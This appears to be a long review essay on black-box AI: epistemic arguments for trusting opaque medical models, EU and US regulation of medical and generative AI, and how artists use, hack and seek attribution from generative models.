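In the theory of knowledge, reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The person who holds the belief does not have to know how the process works. Durán and Jongsma apply a version called computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek first worked out for computer simulations. Their example is a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right if the system is reliable, meaning that it gets most doses right.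 Durán and Formanek's formal condition is roughly this:

$$P(\text{next results right} \mid \text{reliable system}) > P(\text{next results right} \mid \text{earlier results right by luck})$$

This distinguishes a reliable system from one that has been right by luck. It does not establish how reliable a system must be, so someone still has to decide what error rate is tolerable for chemotherapy.

Since nobody can see reliability directly, Durán and Jongsma take over four indicators of it:

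- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's answers with known solutions (verification) and with experimental data (validation).
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact, for example of a bad simplification. A dose that doubled when the patient gained 100 grams would fail.
- **A history of use.** The record includes failures as well as successes, and covers how people designed, coded and ran such systems.
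- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge the system and its results. Durán and Jongsma give this indicator the most attention because medicine depends so heavily on expert judgement.

They do not think a post-hoc explanation can serve the same purpose. It comes from a second algorithm, which the doctor understands no better than the first. Before trusting a heatmap, the doctor would still need some reason to believe that the second algorithm describes the first correctly.

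This is a good objection to post-hoc methods, but it does not apply to readable models, which need no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma suggest only that insisting on readable models might defeat the purpose of using AI. They are also inconsistent about how much insight a user needs. They introduce reliabilism as a view that requires none, but later say that insight into the inner workings is necessary, though not sufficient, to establish that a black box is reliable.

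Durán and Jongsma limit their own argument by adding that a doctor who is justified in believing an output is not yet justified in acting on it. They describe an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics as soon as it predicted a raised risk, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups believe the prediction, and both put safety first. If the predicted risk is 20%, treating every such baby immediately means giving antibiotics to four who would have stayed well for each one who would have fallen ill. However reliable the prediction is, it cannot determine whether that is acceptable. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to discuss the options with patients, and would rather have a system rank several suitable treatments than recommend a single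 one.

### Experts who cannot explain themselves

Anyone who rejects a model because nobody can explain its outputs has to say why the same rule does not exclude doctors. London points out that doctors constantly adjust their decisions for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that no trial has tested. It is often unclear what information they used, or whether an equally qualified colleague would have agreed. Any reasons they give may be rationalisations after the fact.

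*AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) describes a disagreement over whether AI should be held to a higher standard than people. Zerilli and colleagues think that many proposed rules do this, and that the standard is higher than necessary. Günther and Kasirzadeh agree that there is a double standard but defend it.

A common defence of relying on doctors is that people can question them. This is a good defence even if doctors are bad at reporting their own thinking. A radiologist who has to say why she ruled out pneumonia may mention that she never saw last month's film, and she may change her mind once she has. But a hospital can test a model in ways that no doctor would sit through. It can run 10,000 patient records through the model twice, changing only the patient's sex, and count how often the output differs. Partly for this reason, Prince and Savulescu think bias may be easier to find in a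 black box than in a person. Neither kind of scrutiny replaces the other, since questioning can reveal what went wrong with one patient and mass testing can reveal a pattern across thousands.

Ross thinks a better comparison is with laypeople deferring to specialists. Patients cannot follow a specialist's full reasoning and would usually do worse by relying on their own. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that such deference is rational, and Ross adapts Hardwig's conditions to AI. When the stakes are high, a black box is acceptable only for a task that neither people nor readable models have performed on the same scale and that readable models cannot practically do. It must also be impossible to explain the black box satisfactorily in the time available. These conditions rule out many current uses.

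Patients also need a way to tell who the real specialists are. Licensing bodies certify specialists and can revoke their credentials, and independent specialists tend to reach the same conclusions. Ross proposes certifying AI models too, and comparing several that differ in design and training data. Ross concedes that licensing bodies earned their trust over a long history that AI does not have, and suggests that the number of epochs, or passes a network makes through its training data, might substitute for it. This is unconvincing because going over old cases many times is not evidence that a network will succeed with new ones.

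Agreement between models can be misleading too. Very different models in the pneumonia project made the same asthma error, and testing them on data from other hospitals would not have exposed it if those hospitals treated asthmatics the same way.

A patient cannot follow a cardiologist's reasoning, but another cardiologist can check it, and a doctor who cannot explain an MRI scanner can find an engineer who can. Prince and Savulescu acknowledge that nobody can check or explain a black box in this way. They reply that nobody can explain how some medicines work either, and doctors prescribe them anyway. This reply relies on the comparison with drugs, so it has the same weaknesses.

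### Weighing the reasons case by case

Prince and Savulescu think that a black box must be at least as accurate and reliable as doctors, but that its use will probably also need support from at least one other consideration, such as urgency, seriousness, consent or human oversight.

In one of Prince and Savulescu's cases, a woman has had pelvic pain for ten years. A black box proposes a treatment that substantially reduces pain in 70% of patients, though it cannot explain why. Her doctor prefers a treatment that has a 50% chance of working and comes with an explanation. After ten years without answers, she might value the explanation more than the extra 20 percentage points, or she might just want the pain to stop. Prince and Savulescu think the doctor should present both options and let her choose.

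Prince and Savulescu also separate urgency from seriousness. Huntington's disease is serious, but patients live for 15 to 20 years after it begins, so there is time to discuss a treatment plan. In a life-threatening emergency, doctors can generally treat without consent because delay would do harm, and it would be odd to forbid an accurate tool there for lack of an explanation. Decisions that depend on values, such as who receives a donor liver, need reasons even if the system predicts survival very well. Oversight can be looser where the alternative is no care. For patients in remote areas, they would accept a doctor's review on request.

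Oversight usually means that a doctor finds medical reasons for the recommendation. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu distinguish the reasons that led to a decision from the reasons that count in its favour. They argue that people can trust a model based on the second kind alone. For example, Prince and Savulescu imagine a black box that predicts a 70% risk of a heart attack within three months. The doctor justifies treatment by pointing to the patient's jaw pain, swollen ankles and wheezing.

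A clever speaker can also find good-sounding reasons for bad decisions, a problem for this practice that Savulescu has raised with Lim and Schaefer. The doctor's reasons protect the patient only if the doctor is willing to reject a recommendation after finding no good reasons for it. Prince and Savulescu come close to accepting this when they say it is probably wrong to use a prediction that conflicts with medical theory and that nobody can justify, except perhaps when the system is highly accurate and a terminally ill patient with no alternative consents.

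Their framework gives no weights, so two hospitals could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to use a system. *When is it safe to introduce an AI system into healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu, 2026) offers a more definite procedure for deciding when to introduce black boxes, partly because readable versions of large language models may be impossible.

The considerations point in different directions for a black box that flags a blood clot on an emergency lung scan and one that predicts that a patient in intensive care will not survive:

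| Consideration | Emergency scan | Ending treatment as futile |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The hospital can compare past alerts with the final diagnoses. | Deaths may confirm the prediction only because doctors acted on it. |
| Urgency | Minutes can matter. | There is usually time for discussion and a second opinion. |
| Seriousness | The patient may die without treatment. | The patient will probably die once treatment stops. |
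| Consent | Doctors can often treat without it. | The patient's wishes are central, but relatives may have to guess them. |
| Oversight | A doctor takes a quick look at the scan. | Doctors or a court make the decision. |

The emergency scan is about the most favourable case for a black box, but even there accuracy may not be enough. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) discusses a black box that monitors emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a suspected cardiac arrest. It was more sensitive than the dispatchers, but in a randomised trial they did not recognise significantly more arrests with its help. Hildt suspects they hesitated partly because the alerts came without an explanation, though false alarms and poor training may also have contributed.

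Futility is harder, partly because doctors mean different things by it. In *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) distinguish treatment that is very unlikely to work from treatment that would preserve a very poor quality of life. They note that doctors sometimes call a treatment futile when the real problem is its cost. A model can estimate the chance of survival, but people have to decide whether 1% is too low. Prince and colleagues still see a use for AI, because doctors' forecasts near the end of life are often inaccurate and relatives misjudge what the patient would want in a third to a half of cases. They would not exclude black boxes, although they recognise that families and doctors often end up in dispute because the grounds for stopping treatment were unclear.

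Accuracy is the one condition that Prince and Savulescu never waive, and it is also especially hard to establish here. Suppose a model predicts death for 100 patients. Doctors withdraw treatment from 90, who all die, and continue it for ten, of whom two survive. The recorded outcomes match 98 of the 100 predictions. Among the ten who stayed on treatment, however, the model was right only eight times, and nobody knows how many of the other 90 would have lived if their treatment had continued. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. In this example, that leaves mainly the ten patients whose treatment continued, and they may be unusual, since doctors probably continued treatment where they saw some hope.

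## What regulators require of medical and art-generating AI

The European Union's AI Act requires some explanation, some test results and a great deal of documentation, but most of its rules for medical AI do not apply until August 2028. Its rules for generated images are narrower and already apply. The United States is loosening its requirements, and its main rule on disclosing facts about predictive hospital software ends on 28 December 2026.

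The European Commission's overview *AI Act* gives the opacity of AI decisions as one reason for the law, but the law does not ban black-box AI.

### Four articles of the AI Act

The Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex I lists product laws, including those on medical devices. AI that is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. An X-ray classifier is high-risk under Annex I because EU device law requires outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis.

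Article 13 requires transparency towards *deployers*, the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. The *provider*, usually the company that sells the system, must make the system's operation "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. The provider must also write instructions that give the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known conditions that could lower that accuracy and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The instructions must cover technical means of explaining the output, but only "where applicable".

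Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They need to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard it when necessary and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Such oversight depends heavily on staff training, and the EU has relaxed the duty to provide it. Since July 2026, providers and deployers have been required to support their employees' AI literacy but not to guarantee any particular level.

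Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life but sets no minimum figure. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it, and protect the system against attacks such as poisoned training data or deliberately altered inputs.

Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers only systems listed in Annex III. These include triage systems, so a patient ranked last by one could ask for an explanation. An X-ray classifier that missed a patient's pneumonia would be covered only if it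 also had a use listed in Annex III. Even for the triage patient, the hospital's explanation of its decision need not include why the network gave a particular score.

For a pneumonia classifier that a company sells to hospitals, the duties look like this:

| Provision | What it means for the classifier | What the duty concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9, risk management | The company identifies foreseeable harms, such as missed cases on films from portable machines, and reduces them. | Documents, supported by tests |
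| Article 10, data | The training and test films are sufficiently representative of the patients. | Documents about the data |
| Article 11, technical documentation | The company describes the design, training and testing for the assessors. | Documents |
| Article 13, transparency | The instructions give the threshold, the share of cases missed and the conditions that make results worse. | Documents that report test results, plus an explanation where the system can supply one |
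| Article 14, oversight | The radiologist can compare the score with the film and reject it. | Design and staff competence, which an explanation may support |
| Article 15, accuracy and robustness | The classifier performs at the declared level and withstands errors and tampering. | Test results |
| Article 26, the hospital's duties | The hospital follows the instructions, appoints a competent overseer and monitors the classifier. | Records and staff competence |
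| Article 86, explanation to the patient | It does not apply to a system that is high-risk only through Annex I. | Nothing |

The company can therefore probably comply without telling the radiologist why one film scored 0.93. The hospital may not even have to tell the patient that software read the film, because the Act's duty to inform people that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them also applies only to systems listed in Annex III.

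### Medical device law and the new dates

None of the high-risk duties in the table applies yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, including medical devices. It did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 15 or 86. The chapter containing Article 86, which sets out the right to an explanation, has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until the postponed dates. The right therefore probably covers no systems before December 2027.

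A company that sells the first unit of a classifier before August 2028 can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could matter for public hospitals.

Until 2028, a diagnostic classifier in Europe mainly has to satisfy the 2017 Medical Device Regulation. This regulation requires clinical evidence, reliable and repeatable software performance, and instructions that disclose the remaining risks, but it has no general requirement to explain individual outputs. From 2028 the AI Act will also apply, and the body that assesses the device will check the AI requirements in the same procedure.

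The AI Act's requirements may be reduced before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people equally well, and it can limit the corresponding duties in the AI Act, including those in Articles 13 to 15. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by moving the medical device laws to a section of Annex I where only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The Omnibus made that change for machinery but not for medical devices.

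### What counts as "sufficiently transparent"

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output," but the Act does not define that phrase. It could mean knowing how much weight an output deserves, or knowing what produced it. Suppose a hospital knows that, of every 100 past chest X-rays that an AI system scored near 0.93 for pneumonia, 80 turned out to show it. A radiologist then knows how much weight to give a score of 0.93, but not what in the lung produced it.

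The requirement applies to how the provider designs the system, which suggests that a good manual is not enough. But the instructions need to describe explanatory features only "where applicable", so the drafters seem to have expected some high-risk systems to have none. In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti and colleagues (2023), many of them Commission staff, argued that the draft law neither requires explainable AI nor bans black boxes, and relies on documentation and human oversight instead. This seems the better reading of the final text too, although no court has settled it.

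Courts have been more demanding under data protection law. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an explanation. The company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, and providing a complex formula was not enough. However, the rule covers decisions made solely by automated means, so it will rarely help a patient whose radiologist genuinely reviews the film.

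Technical standards were supposed to make the Act's general terms concrete. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that it meets the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one such standard, on quality management, has come out. The rest are still in development, so companies have little guidance on how transparent or accurate their systems must be. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time. The Act can be both too vague and too demanding, since a company that cannot tell what would satisfy an assessor may spend heavily on documents that help nobody.

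Australia's medical device regulations require evidence of safety and performance but do not separately ban black-box AI. The claim sometimes made that Australia bars medical AI that is not transparent enough is probably an overstatement, unless it means only that a manufacturer must give the regulator enough information to evaluate the device.

### Independent review in the United States

In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of non-binding principles. Under these principles, manufacturers should communicate a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic. A manufacturer of a black-box device can therefore follow them by communicating the other information.

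The FDA's binding powers depend on whether software counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision-support software in 2016, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies that exclusion. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued three weeks earlier, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). The CITI Program, which trains researchers, summarises the four conditions for the exclusion:

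1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, and so does not rely primarily on the software.

An X-ray classifier fails the first condition, so it is still a device however well it explains its results. The fourth condition matters more for a program that estimates the risk of pneumonia from symptoms and blood values. If doctors can review the basis of its recommendations, and it meets the other conditions, it is what Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls "non-device" software. If they cannot, the FDA regulates it as a device. American law therefore supervises the opaque version more closely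 rather than prohibiting it.

The law firm Frier Levitt reports that, to help doctors review the basis of a recommendation, the FDA recommends describing the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs, and how the developers built and validated the algorithm. An additive model with readable curves could easily offer more than this. The maker of a black box could also supply every item on the list, but the doctor would still not know why a particular patient had a high score. A condition that seems to require explanation can therefore become, in part, a documentation requirement.

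Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA thinks software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review. This is sensible, since a doctor with two minutes to act cannot study how a model was validated. But the agency has not defined "time-critical", and Covington also lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not address.

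### The end of the federal model label

Much of the predictive software in American hospitals comes with the electronic health record. Since January 2025, developers of federally certified record systems have had to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about each predictive tool they offer, such as a sepsis alert. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for such tools. The source attributes include who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and the data used to train and test it (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024). The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

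ONC, the federal office in charge of certification, has now abolished the label. Its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), known as HTI-5, came out on 28 October 2026. The GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress, gives 28 December as the rule's main effective date, so the old requirement remains in force for a few more weeks. ONC softened other parts of its plan, but not the part on labels. It had proposed to drop 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and dropped 14, a number that Vaidya (2026) also reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

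Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) sets out the reasons. The office found that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients and that compliance costs discouraged investment. It also considered algorithm safety a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the change, and some commenters pointed out that the labels were mainly useful to hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

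The objection is strong. A doctor on a night shift has little use for a description of the training data, but a purchasing committee can use it to see whether a tool was tested on patients like the hospital's own. Hospitals can demand the same information in their contracts, though small ones may lack the bargaining power or expertise. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of these tools fall outside the FDA's device review, which leaves only the discrimination rule at the federal level.

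HTI-5 also ends the developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. Nonalgorithmic contrasts this with a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians who reviewed the rest raised the total to 84%. No label would have contained these figures, because they came from checking the system in use. The public knows them only because the government kept records and a lawsuit forced their release.

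### Labels and training data for generated art

A program used to attribute paintings to artists is neither a medical device nor one of the uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, and it generates no content. The Act's high-risk and labelling duties therefore do not apply to it, and art authentication has only voluntary guidelines. Legal duties do apply to image generators in the EU, mainly under Article 50 of the Act.

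The European Union requires companies that provide image generators to mark the images these produce in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect that they are artificial. The marking must be effective and robust as far as is technically feasible. The rule has applied to new generators since 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

People who use a generator professionally have a separate duty to disclose *deepfakes*, which are artificial or altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and could pass for authentic. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, they must still disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the work. A film-maker could do this in the credits. An abstract picture that nobody would mistake for a record of something real needs no visible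 label under this rule. The generator's provider must still add the machine-readable mark to artistic works, so software may be able to identify a picture as artificial even when a viewer cannot.

The Act leaves the technical details to a code of practice. The code's first draft, from December 2025, combined several methods because each can fail alone. For example, information stored in the image file is easy to strip out, so the draft also included an invisible watermark in the picture itself. A company that signs the code is not legally presumed to comply with Article 50. The Commission assesses whether the code is adequate and can impose common rules if it is not.

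The marks show that AI made a picture but not whose pictures it learned from. Article 53 partly addresses this by requiring providers of *general-purpose models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. Commission guidelines from 2025 extend this category to image generators trained with enough computing power. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply.

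"Sufficiently detailed" is nearly as vague as "sufficiently transparent", but the Commission has issued a template for the summary. Providers describe the main data collections they used and list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. A company that scraped a million domains would list 100,000, so an illustrator whose small portfolio site was among the other 900,000 would not find it there. An illustrator who posted on a large image-sharing site might find that site listed, but the summary would not show whether the company had used their pictures or whether those pictures had influenced the model's output.

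## What artists and rights holders want from opaque generative models

A hospital can check whether a classifier correctly identified pneumonia on a chest X-ray, but nobody can check a generated picture or tune in that way. Bryan-Kinns (2024) writes in *Reflections on Explainable AI for the Arts (XAIxArts)* that the arts have no correct set of outputs and that artists often want surprising or even disturbing results. Artists who ask how a generator works often want to steer the next picture or get the same strange result again, and rarely want a justification of one picture. People whose work went into the training data want to know whether it influenced the output.

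### Explanation as a means of control

Explainable AI for the Arts, or XAIxArts, is a community of researchers and artists that has held workshops since 2023. At the second one, in June 2024, 39 participants made a mind map of the projects on show and the questions they raised. A smaller group used the map to draft a manifesto in two days, displayed the draft as a poster at the conference and revised it after visitors stuck notes on it. Bryan-Kinns, Zheng and colleagues (2025) published the result as *XAIxArts Manifesto*.

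The manifesto criticizes explainable AI as "technocentric" because it mostly explains how a model functions or why it made one decision, and because it serves productivity. The manifesto has four themes. Under empowerment, inclusion and fairness, it calls for consent to any use of data and for tools that suit people with different abilities and technical knowledge. Under valuing artistic practice, it proposes residencies in AI laboratories and artworks that make models understandable through sound, images and interaction. The third theme, hacking and glitches, covers using errors to expose a system's limits. The fourth, openness, calls for data, code and models that artists can examine and change.

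Bryan-Kinns and colleagues use "explainability" broadly to include information about a model's data and performance, which is better called transparency. Their manifesto lists proposals from people who already work in this field, and it contains no evidence that trying these proposals has helped artists understand models better.

Explanations have a more concrete use when they help artists control a model. A musician who plays live with a generator needs to know immediately how a hand movement will change the sound, so a later explanation doesn't help. Other artists work with one model for years. Bryan-Kinns adds that many generators require artists to specify what they want, although artists often discover this by trial and error. In *Explainability Paths for Sustained Artistic Practice with AI*, Tecks, Peschlow and Vigliensoni (2024) similarly criticise text-prompted music generators such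 as Suno, which are quick to use but which few sound artists have made part of a lasting practice. Tecks and colleagues look for explainability in small datasets and in control over the training material.

### A music model with four labelled controls

In *Exploring XAI for the Arts*, Bryan-Kinns, Banar and colleagues (2023) developed one way to give musicians such control. They first reviewed 87 papers on AI music. In 73, the system generated music without human collaboration, and in 76, a person could tell that the system had produced music but not reliably what it had done with their input.

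They then modified MeasureVAE, a model that generates variations on a single measure (bar) of melody. Its encoder network turns a measure into a list of 256 numbers, and its decoder network turns such a list back into a measure. The set of all possible lists is the model's *latent space*, and each of the 256 positions is one of its dimensions. The encoder takes each measure as 24 characters, six per beat, and each character stands for a note, the continuation of a note or a rest.

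The researchers trained the model on 20,000 Irish folk melodies. Anyone could then encode a measure as 256 numbers, change some of them and decode the result to get a new measure. But nobody could predict what a change would do, and changing one number had almost no audible effect, because the model had spread every musical quality across many of the numbers.

To fix this, they reserved four dimensions for four musical attributes: rhythmic complexity, the range between the lowest and highest note, note density (the number of notes in the measure) and the average jump from one note to the next. During training they added a penalty for each attribute to the model's usual loss. For note density, it compares every pair of measures *i* and *j* in a batch of *N*:

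$$L_{\text{density}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big[\tanh(d_i-d_j)-\operatorname{sgn}(a_i-a_j)\big]^2$$

Here *a* is the number of notes in a measure, and *d* is the value the encoder gives that measure in the dimension reserved for density. The function sgn returns only the sign of a difference, as 1, 0 or −1, and tanh maps any number into the range between −1 and 1.

Suppose measure A has four notes and measure B has eight, but the encoder gives A the value 0.5 and B the value 0.1. tanh(0.4) is 0.38 and the sign of 4 − 8 is −1, so the penalty is (0.38 − (−1))², or about 1.90. If training moves B up to 2.0, the penalty falls to about 0.01. Over many batches, the measures line up along this dimension from sparse to dense. The formula uses only the sign of the difference in notes, so it fixes the order of the measures but not how many notes a given value stands for.

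The researchers scored how well each reserved dimension alone predicted its attribute, with 1 as the best score. Note range and note density scored 0.99, the average jump 0.91 and rhythmic complexity 0.80. In a version trained without the penalties, the same four dimensions all scored below 0.001. The model reproduced melodies outside its training set almost as accurately with the penalties (99.68%) as without them (99.77%).

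A musician uses the model through a web page with two square pads. Dragging a dot across one pad changes rhythmic complexity and range, and the other pad controls density and jumps. A white dot marks the original measure so the musician can easily return to it. The page plays each new measure immediately because the researchers had already generated all 10,000 combinations of the four controls, with ten settings each. Coloured maps behind the pads show how each attribute changes across them and how many training melodies lie near each point.

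This resembles a concept-based network in medicine, where a doctor can correct a concept such as "enlarged heart" and see the diagnosis change. The musician learns what a control does, but not why the decoder put an F sharp on the third beat. The other 252 dimensions, the encoder and the decoder remain as opaque as before. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues accept this, and think explanations for artists should convey the "gist" of what a model is doing.

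The researchers had not yet tested whether musicians found the controls useful. They chose the four attributes because other researchers used them, and the controls affect only a single measure of music, not its timbre or the larger structure. Their comparison also favors the new version, because the pads in the version without penalties controlled four arbitrary dimensions that did almost nothing. A fairer comparison, which the researchers suggest, would be with a version that lets users move along the four directions in which the training melodies vary most, even though those directions have no musical names.

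### Error as material

Other artists do not want predictable controls. For *Neural Glitch*, Mario Klingemann randomly altered, deleted or swapped the weights of trained networks so that the damage would show in the pictures. Memo Akten's *Learning to See* feeds live video of phone chargers, pens and cloth to networks trained on pictures of waves, flowers and fire. The networks render the objects as waves, flowers or flames in the same arrangement. Giving a medical model input this different from its training data would be a severe case of distribution shift.

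Broad (2024), in *Using Generative AI as an Artistic Material*, calls this approach hacking and argues that it can expose how generators work. Broad's series *(un)stable equilibrium*, begun in 2019, alters the training of a generative adversarial network. Normally, a generator learns to make pictures that pass for training data, while a discriminator learns to tell the two apart. Broad replaced the training data with a second generator. Each generator learned to imitate the other while the discriminator learned to distinguish them, and an extra term in the loss rewarded each generator for producing more varied colours than the other. Broad started all the networks from random weights and used no outside pictures.

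*Still searching for an (un)stable equilibrium* (Broad, 2026) presents a second series, which shows the training itself. The formula that guides the training contains the logarithm of a quantity that training pushes below zero. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so, as Broad describes it, the network heads for a point it can never reach. The program generates a picture from the same input at every step, and the pictures form a video. Broad hopes viewers will understand training through sensation rather than a technical account, but does not test whether they do. Viewers probably get much of their understanding from the written description of the work.

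*ImageNet Roulette*, by Crawford and Paglen, is a better example of art as explanation. People uploaded photographs of themselves, and the app labelled their faces with categories from ImageNet, one of the most widely used sets of training pictures. Some users got the label "rape suspect" or a racial slur. These labels were in the dataset, so the work gave people direct evidence of what researchers were using to train networks.

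In *Machine Learning Processes as Sources of Ambiguity*, Sivertsen, Salimbeni and colleagues (2024) discuss nine AI artworks, including this app and *Learning to See*. They distinguish the uncertainty in a model's calculations from ambiguity, which lies in how people interpret a work, and argue that artists can create ambiguity at every stage from choosing the data to using the model. They therefore question whether AI designers should always aim for dependability and explainability. However, they chose only works whose artists had published a technical description, so these artists were quite transparent about how they made their work even though they left its meaning open.

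Steph Maj Swanson was less transparent about "Loab", a hollow-eyed woman with red cheeks who became famous online in 2022. Swanson was experimenting with negative prompts, which steer a generator away from a description. Asking for the opposite of Marlon Brando produced a logo with the letters "DIGITA PNTICS", and asking for the opposite of that logo produced the woman. In an interview in Taipei Times (2024), Swanson said that Loab sometimes vanished for several generations of altered images and then came back, often in bloody scenes with children.

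Broad treats Loab as an example of a hidden representation deep inside a generator. That may be right, but Swanson has never named the generator, so nobody else can repeat the experiment. Some people suspected that Swanson had retouched the pictures, which Swanson denies. Even if the pictures are unaltered, they show only that one face kept returning, and nobody knows why. Swanson later gave up making AI images, at least for a time, and described working with the technology as frustrating and limiting.

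### Whether robustness is still a virtue

Whether a system is robust depends on what counts as good performance. Akten's networks presumably perform well when they turn a phone charger into a convincing wave, and a "robust" network that recognised the charger would ruin the piece. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *Material for Thought*, argue more generally that checking AI output for correctness misdirects creative people's effort. They compare a generator to a potter's clay, except that the generator tends to settle on conventional results unless someone keeps disturbing it.

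Some artists think generators have become worse as they have become more accurate. Several participants in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, liked the weirdness of early image generators and found the newer, more realistic ones "corny". In *AI-Experiment* (2026), a generator trained on one painter's work added crowded backgrounds, although the originals usually had plain ones. A computer scientist would call this a hallucination, but the painter liked it and began to paint wild backgrounds himself.

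Artists who value a model's unexpected output still need a tool that works, and often an error they can repeat, though they don't need the output to match a standard answer. A painter who wants more wild backgrounds needs the generator to keep producing them. According to Bryan-Kinns, artists at the first XAIxArts workshop wanted help in re-creating glitches "(somewhat) reliably", such as motion-tracking errors they could use in a performance. Loab, an AI-generated face, became famous because it kept appearing despite so many attempts to change it. A musician on stage may welcome a strange note but not a program that freezes.

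The amount of unpredictability an artist wants can also change during work on a single picture. The novice artists in *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* (2025) wanted some surprise while looking for ideas, but precision and control as the work neared completion. A generator with adjustable unpredictability would therefore be more useful to them than one with a fixed level, whether perfectly robust or chaotic.

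### What viewers learn about a work

Artists also have to decide how much to tell their audience. Bryan-Kinns reports an argument by Cheshta Arora and Debarun Sarkar that a thorough explanation can reduce the value of an AI artwork, because part of the experience is working out what it means. Some artists hide how they used AI for this reason.

In experiments where different people see the same image, those told that AI made it usually rate it lower than those told that a person did, although the size of the effect varies. The difference must therefore come from what viewers believe about the image's origin. A bare AI label is a crude guide to that origin, because it would apply both to a picture made from a single prompt and to a work like *(un)stable equilibrium*, for which the artist redesigned the training. So artists who are legally required to disclose their use of AI may want to say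 what they did themselves.

### Estimating which works influenced a picture

For people whose work is in training data, transparency starts with knowing that it is there. Some novice artists in the 2025 study would not use a generator unless the artists whose pictures it was trained on had given permission, and one also wanted those artists to be paid. Artists can alter their pictures slightly to disrupt training, but researchers have repeatedly found ways to remove or bypass these changes.

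At the XAIxArts workshop, the artist Makayla Lewis asked for explanations of whose work a model had used to generate an output. This source tracing could also support a licensing scheme that pays artists according to their influence on each picture.

A natural definition of influence is counterfactual, meaning that a training picture influenced an output if the output would have been different without it. To test this, researchers would have to remove the picture, retrain the whole model and generate the output again from the same prompt and the same random starting point. Testing each of a million pictures this way would require training a million new models.

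Other methods require less computation. *Influence functions* estimate how a trained model would have changed if one example had been given slightly less weight in training. Another method trains many models on random parts of the data and compares those trained on a given picture with those that were not. *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2023) describes both as hard to scale even to modest datasets. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) instead makes a trained model unlearn the generated picture, then looks for the training pictures that the model has become worse at reconstructing, on the assumption that these had the most influence.

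That paper also describes a demanding test for any such method. Researchers train a new model from scratch without the pictures that the method identified as influential. If the method identified the right ones, the new model should no longer be able to produce the original output. This test can show that a group of pictures mattered together, but an illustrator wants to know whether their own pictures mattered.

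### Attribution decay

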